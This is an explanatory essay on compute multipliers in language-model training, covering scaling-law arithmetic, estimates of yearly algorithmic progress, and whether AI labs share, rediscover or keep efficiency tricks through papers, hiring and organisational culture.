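# Compute multipliers and architecture tricks: whether AI labs share them, rediscover them or keep them

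## What a compute multiplier is, and what it means for labs to share one

Labs train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, by adjusting billions of numbers in a neural network until it predicts text well. Arithmetic accounts for most of the cost of a training run. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The total number of these operations in a run is its training compute. The largest runs have probably passed $10^{26}$ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

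A compute multiplier is a change to a network's architecture, training method or data that lets a lab reach the same performance with less training compute. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek all look for such changes, publish some of them and keep others to themselves. If every lab ends up with the same multipliers, the lab with the most chips should lead, but otherwise a lab with fewer chips might stay ahead by using multipliers its rivals don't have.

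### The definition and its arithmetic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the idea in dollars in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Suppose a model that costs $10 million to train solves 40% of some set of coding tasks, and a $100 million model solves 60%. A lab that finds a 2x multiplier can reach 40% for $5 million and 60% for $50 million. Amodei wrote that every frontier company regularly finds multipliers, often small ones (about 1.2x), sometimes medium ones (about 2x) and occasionally very large ones (about 10x). He said companies put the whole gain into training smarter models instead of spending less, because smarter models are worth so much to them.

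One number can describe such a gain because performance follows compute along a fairly smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a version that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), $D$ is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and $E$ is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Training compute is roughly $6ND$, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data takes about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The exponents are well below one. With an exponent of 0.3, doubling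 the data shrinks the data term by only about a fifth. Steady improvement therefore takes ever larger multiples of compute, so it is natural to measure a better method by the multiple it saves.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines the compute-equivalent gain of a trick. A model trained without the trick, with compute $C$ spent as well as possible, gets a score $p$, and a model trained with the trick on the same $C$ gets a score $p^*$. The gain is $C'/C$, where $C'$ is the compute the old method would need to reach $p^*$.

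The result holds for one family of models, at one scale, on one test, so "a 2x trick" always means 2x on a particular task in a particular setup. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early method of training a model to follow instructions, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of more than 3,900x at following instructions and none on many other language benchmarks. They worked from other people's published results and have little confidence in any single figure, but measurement noise doesn't explain a spread that wide.

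Effective compute is training compute times the compute multipliers of the methods used. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) estimated that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. Raw compute grew by a factor of 300,000 over the same period, which leaves a factor of 25 for better methods.

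Ten tricks of 1.2x each come to $1.2^{10}$, or about 6.2x, if the gains multiply. They might not. Two tricks that remove the same waste overlap, and if the ten gains merely added up, the total would be 3x. Suppose they do multiply, and give lab A $10^{26}$ FLOP and lab B $10^{25}$. If both labs use all ten tricks, A has $6.2 \times 10^{26}$ of effective compute, B has $6.2 \times 10^{25}$, and A is still ten times ahead. If only B has the tricks, A's lead shrinks to 1.6x. If only A has them, it grows to 62x. (All of this supposes that a trick is worth as much at B's scale as at A's, which is false for some of the most important ones.)

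Amodei's version includes ways of running a model more efficiently on the chips, which save money without reducing the number of operations. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay of February 2026 whose author admits to having no experience of training such models, describes how this can lead to double counting. A lab might keep its chips 60% busy, then buy more and drop to 40% because the bigger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers get back to 60%, they have made a 1.5x improvement, but anyone who multiplies that 1.5x by the growth in chips counts the same thing twice.

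### The kinds of trick

A mixture-of-experts model has many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to only a few of them. The model can hold far more parameters than it uses on any one token, so the compute per token stays low. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts the gain at about 2x, or perhaps 3x for the more elaborate version in DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024.

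Attention lets a model use information from earlier tokens when it processes the current one. It needs a store of numbers, the key-value cache, that grows with the length of the text. Multi-query attention, from 2019, makes the store much smaller but loses some quality. Two later variants, grouped-query attention and multi-head latent attention, recover most of that quality while keeping the store small. These variants mainly allow models to handle longer texts, and the forum essay's author could not find a figure for the value of that.

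An optimiser is the rule that turns the model's errors into small changes to its parameters. The simplest, stochastic gradient descent, applies the same step size to every parameter, while AdamW adjusts the step size for each parameter based on the recent history of its errors. An optimiser that reaches the same loss in half the steps is a 2x multiplier, as long as each step takes the same amount of compute.

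A lab can gain a compute multiplier just by changing the balance of model size and data. For a given compute budget of $6ND$, it can train a large model on little data or a smaller model on more. An influential 2020 scaling law favored models that were too large for their data, and DeepMind's Chinchilla paper corrected the ratio in 2022. Ho and colleagues calculate that this correction cuts the compute needed by 2x to 4x at the scale of the frontier models of their time.

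Data filtering means throwing out duplicated, garbled or uninformative text before training and choosing the mix of what remains. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), suggests that better data may explain most of the recent efficiency gains. Part of that comes from distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model and makes efficiency gains harder to measure. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the teacher's training compute, but the 3% leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

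Reinforcement learning for reasoning is a further stage of training in which the model writes out long chains of thought on problems whose answers a program can check, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to right answers. Ho's essay lists an estimate that early reasoning models gained roughly 10x on benchmarks of mathematics and graduate-level science. The forum essay counts the whole method among changes that can't really be expressed as efficiency. It isn't obvious which view is right, because the gain is large on problems with checkable answers, but Amodei too claims it only for certain measurable tasks and similar reasoning.

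### How fast the gains accumulate

The combined effect of the tricks that the field adopts in a year is its yearly rate of software progress. Hernandez and Brown retrained a series of image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark model of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, which means it halved every 16 months, or improved by about 1.68x a year. Amodei cites the same 1.68x and guesses that the rate had reached about 4x a year by 2025. For language models, Ho and colleagues fitted their scaling law to 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The central estimate is about 2.7x a year.

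In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used another method, looking for newer models that matched older ones on less compute. Their estimates ranged from 2x to 400x a year, with a middle value around 10x, but they offer them only as a sanity check. In February 2026, Ho gave a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x, including post-training (everything after the first long stage of training on text). He added that his guess might change from day to day.

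The disagreement has not narrowed since. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates, ranging from about 9% a year to 3.2x a year, but they don't all measure the same thing. The highest concerns the cost of running models. The lowest, from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), excludes changes whose worth grows with scale, chiefly the move to the Transformer (the architecture of nearly all current language models) and the Chinchilla correction.

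Forecasters tend to use estimates from the middle of the range. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies 1.5x a year from better hardware, 2.5x from higher spending and 3x from better algorithms, and rounds the product down to 10x a year of growth in effective compute. That 10x covers all three factors, whereas Ho's 10x is for software alone.

Nearly all of these figures rest on an assumption that bears directly on whether labs share their tricks. For each model, an outside researcher has a release date, a score and some estimate of the model's size, data or compute. The quality of the lab's methods is missing. So researchers let the calendar stand in for it. Ho and colleagues, for example, replace the data $D$ in the scaling law with "effective data",

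$$D_{\text{eff}} = D\,e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)},$$

where $Y$ is the year of release, $Y_0$ is a reference year and $\beta'$ is the rate of progress. They treat $N$ the same way. Two models from the same date then get the same multiplier, whoever trained them.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that this assumption would rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI in 2025, or xAI having better ones than a university. Ho, whose own paper made the assumption, now calls it clearly false. It also biases estimates of progress, and the direction depends on how labs behave. If the labs with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes gains from the methods to the data and underestimates progress. If a lab with good methods can outperform its rivals with modest data and therefore uses no more, the fit overestimates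 progress.

Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45% a year. The estimate came out at 16.5% when method quality and data size had a correlation of 0.5, and at 93% when the correlation was −0.5. He also noticed that the exponent $\beta$ is near 0.37 in experiments with fixed algorithms but near 0.04 in the fit by Ho and colleagues. Taken at face value, that would mean Ho and colleagues overstated progress about ninefold, though Whitfill grants that the two kinds of study differ in many other ways.

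Comparing models directly has the same problem. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well on roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that difference came from a month of progress across the whole field, the yearly rate would be $5^{12}$, or more than 200 million-fold. It makes more sense as a gap between the two labs, if the compute estimates are right. The yearly estimates of progress aren't evidence that labs are equally efficient, because they mostly rest on that assumption.

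### Three claims that "shared" runs together

In his essay, Amodei predicted that both American and Chinese labs would soon apply DeepSeek's efficiency innovations, to the extent that the American labs had not already discovered them. He also predicted that American companies would soon match DeepSeek's costs, but that "they won't do this by copying DeepSeek", because their own costs were following the same downward trend. Both predictions could be right. Together they involve three separate claims, and people who say that labs "share" their tricks often mean all three at once.

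Saying that labs share a trick can involve three separate claims. The first is that the trick works in another lab's recipe, meaning its full combination of architecture, data, optimiser, settings and training stages. The trick is fungible if it gives about the same gain there. The second claim, diffusion, is that the other lab can learn the trick from a paper, a released model, a new employee, a rumour or close study of a product. The third, independent rediscovery, is that the other lab finds the trick without having learned it, directly or indirectly, from the first lab.

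A trick can be fungible without spreading or being rediscovered, as a hypothetical version of the Chinchilla correction shows. DeepMind published the correct ratio of model size to training data, but suppose it had kept the ratio secret and nobody had talked. Finding the ratio meant training a great many models of different sizes, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this expense is part of the reason the old error lasted until 2022. A rival without the budget for those runs would have gone on wasting half its compute or more, even though the correct ratio would have worked in its models as soon as the rival learned it.

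Suppose instead that DeepMind publishes, but the rival sells a cheap product and must keep its model small whatever the training budget, so it can't choose the ratio. This is a case of diffusion alone. The rival's researchers read the paper and understand it completely, but they gain nothing from it. They would not have run the experiments themselves, because they have no use for the answer.

In the last case, DeepMind still keeps the ratio secret and the rival's model is still small, but the rival runs the experiments anyway to prepare for a larger product that it later cancels. The rival independently finds the same ratio, but only DeepMind benefits from it.

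Even if a trick reaches every lab, the time it takes matters, and how much it matters depends on the field's yearly rate of progress, which is uncertain. At Ho's 10x a year, a 2x trick is worth between three and four months of progress. At Amodei's 4x, it is worth six months. According to the forum essay, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, beyond the Transformer itself, total no more than about 10x, or roughly 30% a year. At that rate, the same trick is worth more than two and a half years. If a rival needs one year to find the trick independently, other improvements make the rival ten times more efficient in the meantime at Ho's rate, but only 1.3 times more efficient at 30% a year, which doesn't make up for the 2x it was missing.

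## The view that all leading labs end up with the same tricks

Suppose every leading lab has a trick within a few months of its discovery. The lab that found it then gains little from having been first. Some people who work in or close to the industry think this is roughly what happens, and their reasons come down to four premises:

1. Labs train similar networks on similar chips, so they run into the same bottlenecks.
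2. Their researchers read the same papers and so start from the same methods.
3. They hire from one small pool of people, who change jobs often and talk to each other.
4. Each lab can use its rivals' products and take apart any model that a rival releases.

On this view, when one leading lab finds a trick, the others should soon have it too. Labs face the same bottlenecks and read the same papers, so they would find the same tricks independently. Job changes and open products would spread a trick even if only one lab found it.

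Limiting the claim to leading labs also makes it easier to support. A lab that misses too many tricks stops making competitive models, and people stop counting it as a leader. The remaining labs would look somewhat alike even if few tricks spread between labs.

### DeepSeek-V3 on the cost curve

DeepSeek reported that training DeepSeek-V3 cost about $6 million, and the model came close to the best American ones on some important tasks. Amodei argued that the cost was about what the usual yearly decline in training costs would predict, so it didn't show that DeepSeek had efficiency tricks other labs lacked.

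He compares V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months before he wrote, for what he calls "a few $10M's". He assumes that the cost of reaching a given performance falls about 4x a year. By January 2025, then, a model as good as 3.5 Sonnet should have been 3 to 4 times cheaper to train. V3 was not as good. Amodei puts it about 2x behind on the scaling curve, which means that a lab could have trained a model like V3 for half the price of Sonnet even with no progress in methods. The two factors multiply:

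$$4 \times 2 = 8$$

V3 could therefore have cost about an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier and still have been "on trend". Amodei doesn't give an exact cost for Sonnet, but 8 times V3's $6 million is $48 million. If Sonnet cost less than that, V3 was a little behind the trend, which would fit his description of DeepSeek as "on-trend at best".

The 8x is the top of the range. Amodei also says that V3 came close to American models 7 to 10 months older. At 4x a year, the fall over that interval is 2.2x to 3.2x, and doubling it gives 4.5x to 6.3x.

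The result depends even more on the yearly rate, which is a guess. For a gap of one year, the expected saving is twice the rate: 8x at Amodei's 4x a year, 3.4x at the 1.68x a year that he cites from 2020, and 20x at the 10x a year that Ho favours. The 1.68x leaves out cheaper hardware, which a trend in dollars ought to include. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was 5 times cheaper, which would put DeepSeek ahead of the 1.68x trend and far behind the 10x trend.

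DeepSeek and Anthropic could have had different tricks even if V3 was exactly on trend. Amodei credits DeepSeek with innovations in managing the key-value cache and in pushing mixture-of-experts further than before. Anthropic might have cut its own costs just as much with better data, in which case each lab could still gain by learning the other's tricks. The calculation supports the weaker claim that DeepSeek's total multiplier was not much larger than its rivals'. It also assumes that all labs share the same cost curve, which Whitfill objects to.

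Amodei was arguing for tighter US export controls on AI chips. If all labs make the same efficiency gains, the ones with the most chips stay ahead, so restricting chips makes sense. The controls would achieve much less if a lab could make up for a shortage of chips with private tricks.

### How much an insider knows

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates how much outsiders miss. He compares working at a frontier AI company, with access to its private information, to having a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise know some months from now. He guesses that the two would be equally useful if the crystal ball saw 2.5 months ahead. The company staff he asked gave a similar median answer, though he would like someone to run a proper survey.

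He doesn't think the companies have "that much secret sauce". His main evidence is that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are not far behind closed ones, even though the open models' developers have less compute and worse data. He admits that many of these developers probably trained on the outputs of stronger models, so the gap in scores understates how far behind their methods are.

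Shlegeris's 2.5 months measures how much the information would help him make AI go well, not how long a trick takes to get out. On that measure, he ranks algorithms and architecture as historically the least important kind of inside knowledge. A trick that halves the cost of training could be almost useless to him if it leaves the risks unchanged. He also notes that open-weight developers still keep their data mixes secret, and thinks this matters little. It may matter a lot for efficiency, though, since Ho suspects that better data explains most of the recent gains. Shlegeris is also an unusually well-connected outsider, so his 2.5 months is what remains after he has heard the rumours.

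As far as he knows, relatively little was widely known across the frontier companies without also being public. This is some evidence against the view that job changes and gossip make the labs alike. If tricks regularly passed privately between labs, insiders at all of them should share knowledge that outsiders lack. Perhaps tricks become public almost as fast as they pass between labs. If not, the remaining secrets mostly stay with the labs that found them.

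### The four-minute mile

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho asks whether labs with about a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up by copying. Economists call the benefit one firm gets from another's research a spillover. Ho describes three ways spillovers happen between AI labs: researchers gossip, change employers, and reconstruct rivals' methods from public information.

Ho thinks spillovers could be especially fast because of what he calls "four minute mile" effects. Roger Bannister ran the first mile in under four minutes in 1954, and other runners soon did the same. Similarly, a lab with ten ideas may not know which will work, and would have to pay for experiments on all ten to find out. Once a rival has shown that one of them works, the lab can put all its effort into that one. Ho's examples include the reasoning models that several labs released within months of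 OpenAI's o1.

Such cases should not be counted as independent rediscovery, though they can look like it because the second lab does much of the work itself. The second lab learned from the first that the work was worth doing, which may be the most valuable thing to know.

Ho doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Rich labs also read poor labs' papers and hire their researchers, so spillovers do little to close the gap. Even a lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need a new training run of perhaps three months, in which the field improves by 1.4x at Amodei's rate or 1.8x at Ho's. These are reasons to doubt that poor labs can catch up, but they are compatible with the view that labs share their tricks, and the two-way spillovers support it.

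### The older theory of multiple discovery

The idea that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place is much older than AI. Ogburn and Thomas argued for it in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), which listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, many at about the same time. Four astronomers discovered sunspots in 1611, Newton and Leibniz both invented the calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed descriptions of the telephone within hours of each other in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention doesn't depend on any single inventor. Some entries are open to dispute, because the claimants may have known of each other's work or one version was much more complete than the other.

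The sociologist Robert Merton went further in a 1961 paper. He called such cases multiples, and discoveries that only one person had made singletons. In a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", which would make singletons the cases that need explaining. Many are singletons simply because nobody has a reason to make a discovery again once it is widely known. Merton also discussed Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death and were made again by other scientists. Merton (1963) later pointed out that historians, engineers, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all drawn attention to multiples over the previous century and a half.

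According to a passage in *Merton's sociology of science* (2009), Merton held that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" under two conditions: the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated, and an appreciable number of investigators are working on the problem. Many AI tricks meet both conditions. For example, every lab that serves long texts has trouble with the size of the key-value cache, and they can all start from the same published variants of attention. If one lab found a better variant and kept it secret, Merton's theory implies that another would find it too. The theory gives less reason to expect this of a trick whose value only appears in very large training runs, because few labs can afford to look for it.

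The theory is also vague about timing. Gregor Mendel presented his laws of heredity in 1865, and three botanists rediscovered them in 1900. Findings made 35 years apart still count as a multiple discovery, but in AI a delay of one or two years could decide which lab leads.

The theory also falls short of the claim about labs, because a discovery counts as a multiple if two people make it, whereas the claim requires every leading lab to have the trick. Suppose a lab has four rivals, and each independently has an even chance of finding its secret trick within a year. The chance that at least one finds it is $1 - 0.5^4$, or about 94%, but the chance that all four do is $0.5^4$, or about 6%. Most labs could therefore lack most tricks even if independent discovery were very common, unless the tricks also spread.

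### How a trick gets out

Anthropologists in Ogburn's day similarly debated whether a people had invented its tools or borrowed them. The evidence mostly pointed to borrowing, which is much easier than inventing. AI labs also have several ways to borrow techniques.

The easiest way for a lab to learn a rival's trick is to read a paper about it. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and DeepSeek has published its multi-head latent attention and a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO. A paper usually describes the idea and gives supporting results, but a rival may still need to know what the researchers tried without success.

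When a company releases a model's weights, anyone can inspect the architecture and count the parameters, but they can't tell from the weights how many tokens the company trained it on, as Amodei notes about DeepSeek-V3, or how it mixed the data. Companies can also withhold the weights whenever they like. Alibaba releases most of its models but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI.

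Using a closed product reveals less. The speed of its answers gives a rough idea of the model's size. Some products display the model's chain of thought, as DeepSeek's R1 did, while o1 showed only the final answer. Rivals can also train on the outputs, which passes on abilities but doesn't reveal the methods behind them. Shlegeris expects outsiders to learn less from products in future, because companies increasingly sell finished applications, such as coding agents, where users can't be sure what the model is doing.

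Labs also learn something about each other's methods through rumour. Shlegeris often hears good gossip about one company from friends at another, and researchers occasionally tell him things that seem to be important proprietary secrets. Rumours rarely include all the details needed to copy a method, but a lab that hears a rival has made one work at scale gets most of the benefit of knowing it can be done, without waiting for the rival's product.

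Job interviews can reveal more specific details. They are the most frequent way that technical details leak, according to an article by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, which Wallstreetcn republished as *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* (roughly, "From interns on 5,000 yuan a day to salaries above 100 million, the fight for AI talent goes mad"). Some candidates quietly explain how their current team does things, so a rival can learn from them without hiring them.

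### Buying recipes

The same article, from 2026, describes the hiring of researchers in China as "buying recipes". A recipe includes the size of the model, the mix of data, the order of the training stages, the key tricks and knowledge of what failed. One complete experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan, sometimes more than 100 million (about $14 million), so it can be cheaper to hire someone who has already seen the result. A recruiter told 36Kr that only about 200 people in China could lead a large pretraining effort.

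Wallstreetcn names two researchers who changed labs. Zhou Chang, who had led multimodal pretraining at Alibaba, joined ByteDance in the second half of 2024 for a salary in the tens of millions of yuan. The article credits him with rapid progress on image and video models, which became the basis of ByteDance's video generator, Seedance. Cheng Ye'an, a core contributor to Zhipu's GLM-4.5, moved to Moonshot and worked on training its K3 model to write code as an agent, which was a strength of Zhipu's. These accounts come from recruiters and unnamed insiders, and recruiters have an interest in making such people sound indispensable. Still, both researchers went on to do similar work for a competitor, which is when they would be most likely to bring a recipe with them.

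The most prominent American move of 2026 was Noam Shazeer's, from Google to OpenAI. Shazeer co-wrote the Transformer paper, was an early developer of mixture-of-experts models and co-led the Gemini models until this year. He announced the move on 17 June, according to Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that Shazeer would lead its architecture research, according to Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*.

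Google had brought Shazeer back less than two years earlier through a reported $2.7 billion deal with his start-up, Character.AI. Quartz (2026) reports that the deal required Shazeer to return but gave Google only a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's technology. Google seems to have wanted him at least as much as the technology, but it couldn't keep him.

It is not public how much of Gemini's recipe has reached OpenAI with him. Huxiu's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026) argues that OpenAI most needs his judgement. An improvement that works in a small model may fail in the largest one, and tricks that work separately may not work together. Few people have enough experience of very large training runs to guess well which changes will still work.

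### What the pay suggests

Staff moves are evidence that tricks spread between labs, but they can't show that labs would have found the tricks independently. If Zhou took Alibaba's methods to ByteDance, then both companies have them, but ByteDance got them from Alibaba. This would matter if staff stopped moving, for instance because a lab persuaded its key people to stay. Rivals would still find some of that lab's tricks in time, but they would have to do without any that spread only through hiring.

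The pay counts more directly against the view, because no company would offer tens of millions of yuan for a recipe it could download. Epoch AI also estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. If the best-paying labs attract the people with the best recipes, tricks will move mainly to those labs.

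But labs can have good reason to pay researchers a lot even if tricks spread quickly, because they spend so much on compute. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion a year on training and experiments, and a new researcher brings a 1.2x trick that would have reached the lab three months later anyway. The trick lets the lab do the same work for about $833 million a year, which saves about $42 million over the three months. The lab could pay the researcher $10 million for those months and still save about $32 million. High pay may therefore show only that getting a trick a few months early is worth a lot. It may also be payment for tricks the researcher has yet to find, in which case it is weak evidence of how scarce the existing ones are.

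When a researcher leaves, the old employer still has the trick, unless nobody else there understood it. ByteDance guards against that by keeping two teams of similar ability in its most important research areas, according to an employee cited by Wallstreetcn. Seed, its AI research division, lost nearly 70 key technical staff in one year. If the precaution works, each of those departures could give a rival ByteDance's methods without ByteDance losing them.

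Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese labs with far less compute than the American leaders, use much more of it on experiments than on final training runs. If rivals' tricks came ready to use, these labs could skip most of their experiments and put that compute into the final run. They may be looking for new tricks of their own, but they probably also need the experiments to find out which of their rivals' methods work and how to get them working in their own models.

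## The view that organisational culture decides who gains from the tricks

If labs like MiniMax and Zhipu still need so many experiments, learning about a trick may be easier than getting it to work. Suppose two labs have both read about ten tricks, each of which multiplies a lab's effective compute by 1.2 if it works. Lab A gets all ten working, for a total gain of 6.2x. Lab B gets six working, gives up on two, and implements the last two so badly that each divides its effective compute by 1.2. Its total gain is $1.2^{6-2}$, or about 2.1x. Lab A ends up three times as efficient as Lab B, even though both knew about the same tricks.

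People who think that organisational culture matters most can accept that the known tricks are available to every lab. They think labs differ in how well they find, test, choose and combine tricks, and that this depends on how a lab works, such as who gets chips for an idea, who can stop a failing project and whether people report bad results honestly. Labs plausibly do differ in this ability, but it's hard to show that culture is the reason, because a lab with good habits usually has good people and good data as well.

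### What Liang and Lambert claim

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, made the case in a July 2024 interview, which appears in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. The interviewer asked whether rivals would quickly copy multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek had published two months earlier. Liang answered that secrecy gives only temporary protection. He said DeepSeek's real protection is its staff, who build up know-how and form "an organization and culture capable of innovation". He agreed that technology has no secrets, but said that copying it still takes time and money.

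Liang thought at the time that the best Chinese labs needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to weaker architecture and training, and another factor of two to poorer use of data. Most of his Chinese rivals were building on the published design of Meta's Llama, which he considered two generations out of date.

The evidence on DeepSeek's own models fits his account fairly well. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. DeepSeek had developed only 5 of the 17 he lists for V3, and he suspects that even this overstates its share, because developers prefer to cite their own work. DeepSeek's best-known model was mostly a combination of other people's tricks. (Barnett could only count published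 innovations, so his list can't show what closed labs keep to themselves.)

*Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, from Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes in detail how training teams work. Lambert led post-training of the open Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and he draws on his own projects and on private conversations with leaders at frontier labs. He argues that a lab can do a lot of good research and still fail because it can't combine the results in one model. In his view, information about what works has to come up from the people who run the experiments, and senior managers wreck the process if they insist on particular results before releasing a model.

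Lambert thinks Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google have this kind of culture, and that Meta was still looking for it. But he infers this partly from how fast they release good models, so their success isn't independent evidence that the culture works.

### Gaps between firms in other industries

Firms with access to the same technology can differ a lot in what they get out of it. In *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), Chad Syverson reported that within a narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity typically makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Most of a plant's advantage is still there a year later.

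Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen looked for the cause in management. For *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007), their team interviewed managers at 732 manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and scored each firm on 18 practices, such as tracking output and dealing with poor performers. Firms with better scores were more productive and profitable. This was only a correlation, but Bloom and other colleagues later ran an experiment, *Does Management Matter?* (2013), in which they gave free consulting to randomly chosen Indian textile plants. Productivity at those plants rose by about 17% in the first year.

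So management does cause some of the gap. But 17% is about the size of one small trick, far less than a factor of two. Weaving is also routine work with known best practices. Good management might matter more in research, because so much research effort is wasted, or less, because nobody can write down the right procedure.

Copying takes skill too. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal defined the term as a firm's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. They argued that this ability depends on what the firm already knows, much of which it learns by doing its own research. On their account, the experiments at MiniMax and Zhipu help those labs become able to use spillovers, so they aren't evidence that spillovers have failed.

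Lambert (2026), in *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, describes training work in similar terms, as a job in which a researcher has to absorb an enormous amount quickly from the literature and the company's own software. He adds that students are good at this because they drop their assumptions about what ought to work. According to Liang, DeepSeek built V2 mostly with new graduates and doctoral students. Prior knowledge helps a lab absorb a new method, as Cohen and Levinthal argue, but people who know the old method well may be slower to give it up.

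Some of what a lab needs may not be in the papers. The sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, from a Canadian design. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he reported finding nobody who had built a working one from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had all had personal contact with someone who already had one, and even that didn't guarantee success. For example, the length of one electrical lead mattered, but at first nobody thought to mention it. Collins called this kind of skill tacit knowledge.

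A training recipe should be easier to copy than a laser, because another lab can run the same code. Lambert's experience suggests that it is. More than 20 people at Ai2 worked on Tülu 3, a post-training recipe that Ai2 published in full in November 2024. He estimates that two to four focused engineers could apply its methods elsewhere, and that pushing the frontier takes about ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. If he's right, tacit knowledge protects a lab mainly while its documentation is poor. A rival with only an ordinary technical report is more like Collins's laser builders.

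### From a promising idea to a working model

Most ideas for improving a model don't work, and a lab has to find out which ones do without using much compute. Suppose it has 100 ideas, of which 10 would lower the loss by 0.01 and 90 would do nothing. For each idea, it trains one small model with the change and one without. The loss also varies randomly between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.01, which is as large as the effect of a good idea. The model with the change will have the lower loss about 76% of the time if the idea is good and 50% of the time if it is useless. If the lab adopts every idea that passes this test, it ends up with about 8 good ideas and 45 useless ones.

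Running every comparison four times raises the 76% to 92%, but it takes four times the compute and still lets through half of the useless ideas. The lab could set a higher bar, but it would then reject more good ideas. A researcher who can rule out 60 of the useless ideas before anyone tests them saves 60% of the compute. Researchers often call this ability taste, and it acts like a compute multiplier on experiments.

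The lab also has to guess which gains will carry over to a larger model. Labs usually test ideas at several sizes and discard most of them at the smallest. For Tülu 3, Lambert's team ran about 80% of its experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters, 19% on one with 70 billion, and a handful on one with 405 billion. A run at the smallest size took 8 or 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips for less than a day, while a run at the largest took 256 of them for several days. A single three-day run at the largest size uses as many chip-hours as at least 24 small ones. Lambert says results carried over well from small models to large ones, and that moving to a different base model was harder. But this was post-training, where experiments take little enough compute to be run on fairly big models.

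All these tests compete with the final training run for chips. Lambert (2026), in *How open model ecosystems compound*, says that most of the compute behind a leading model goes on research and development. Whether that is wise depends on what the research finds. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute. If it uses 20 on experiments and finds tricks that make the rest 1.5 times as effective, it has $80 \times 1.5 = 120$ units of effective compute for the final run. If it uses 50 and finds 3x, it has 150. If it uses 80 and finds 6x, it has 120 again. A lab with better taste might find the 6x with 50 units and have 300, twice the first lab's best result.

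Liang told an interviewer that in 2024 anyone at DeepSeek with an idea could use the training cluster without approval, and that managers assigned more people and chips once the idea looked promising. Multi-head latent attention began this way, when a young researcher summarised how attention methods had evolved and thought of designing an alternative. A team then spent months getting it to work. An AI researcher told the same interviewer that most companies would have rejected the idea at the start because they lacked confidence.

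Liang was still describing DeepSeek this way in 2026. Royle (2026), in *Despite China’s 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don’t*, quotes him as saying that staff have no performance targets and that assigned work should take up no more than half their time. Liang also said the company can avoid overtime because it does very few things. Royle describes the occasion as a discussion with staff, but The Low Down traces the remarks to a PDF that circulated online as a transcript of a meeting with investors. If he was speaking to investors, Liang had good reason to make his company sound unusual.

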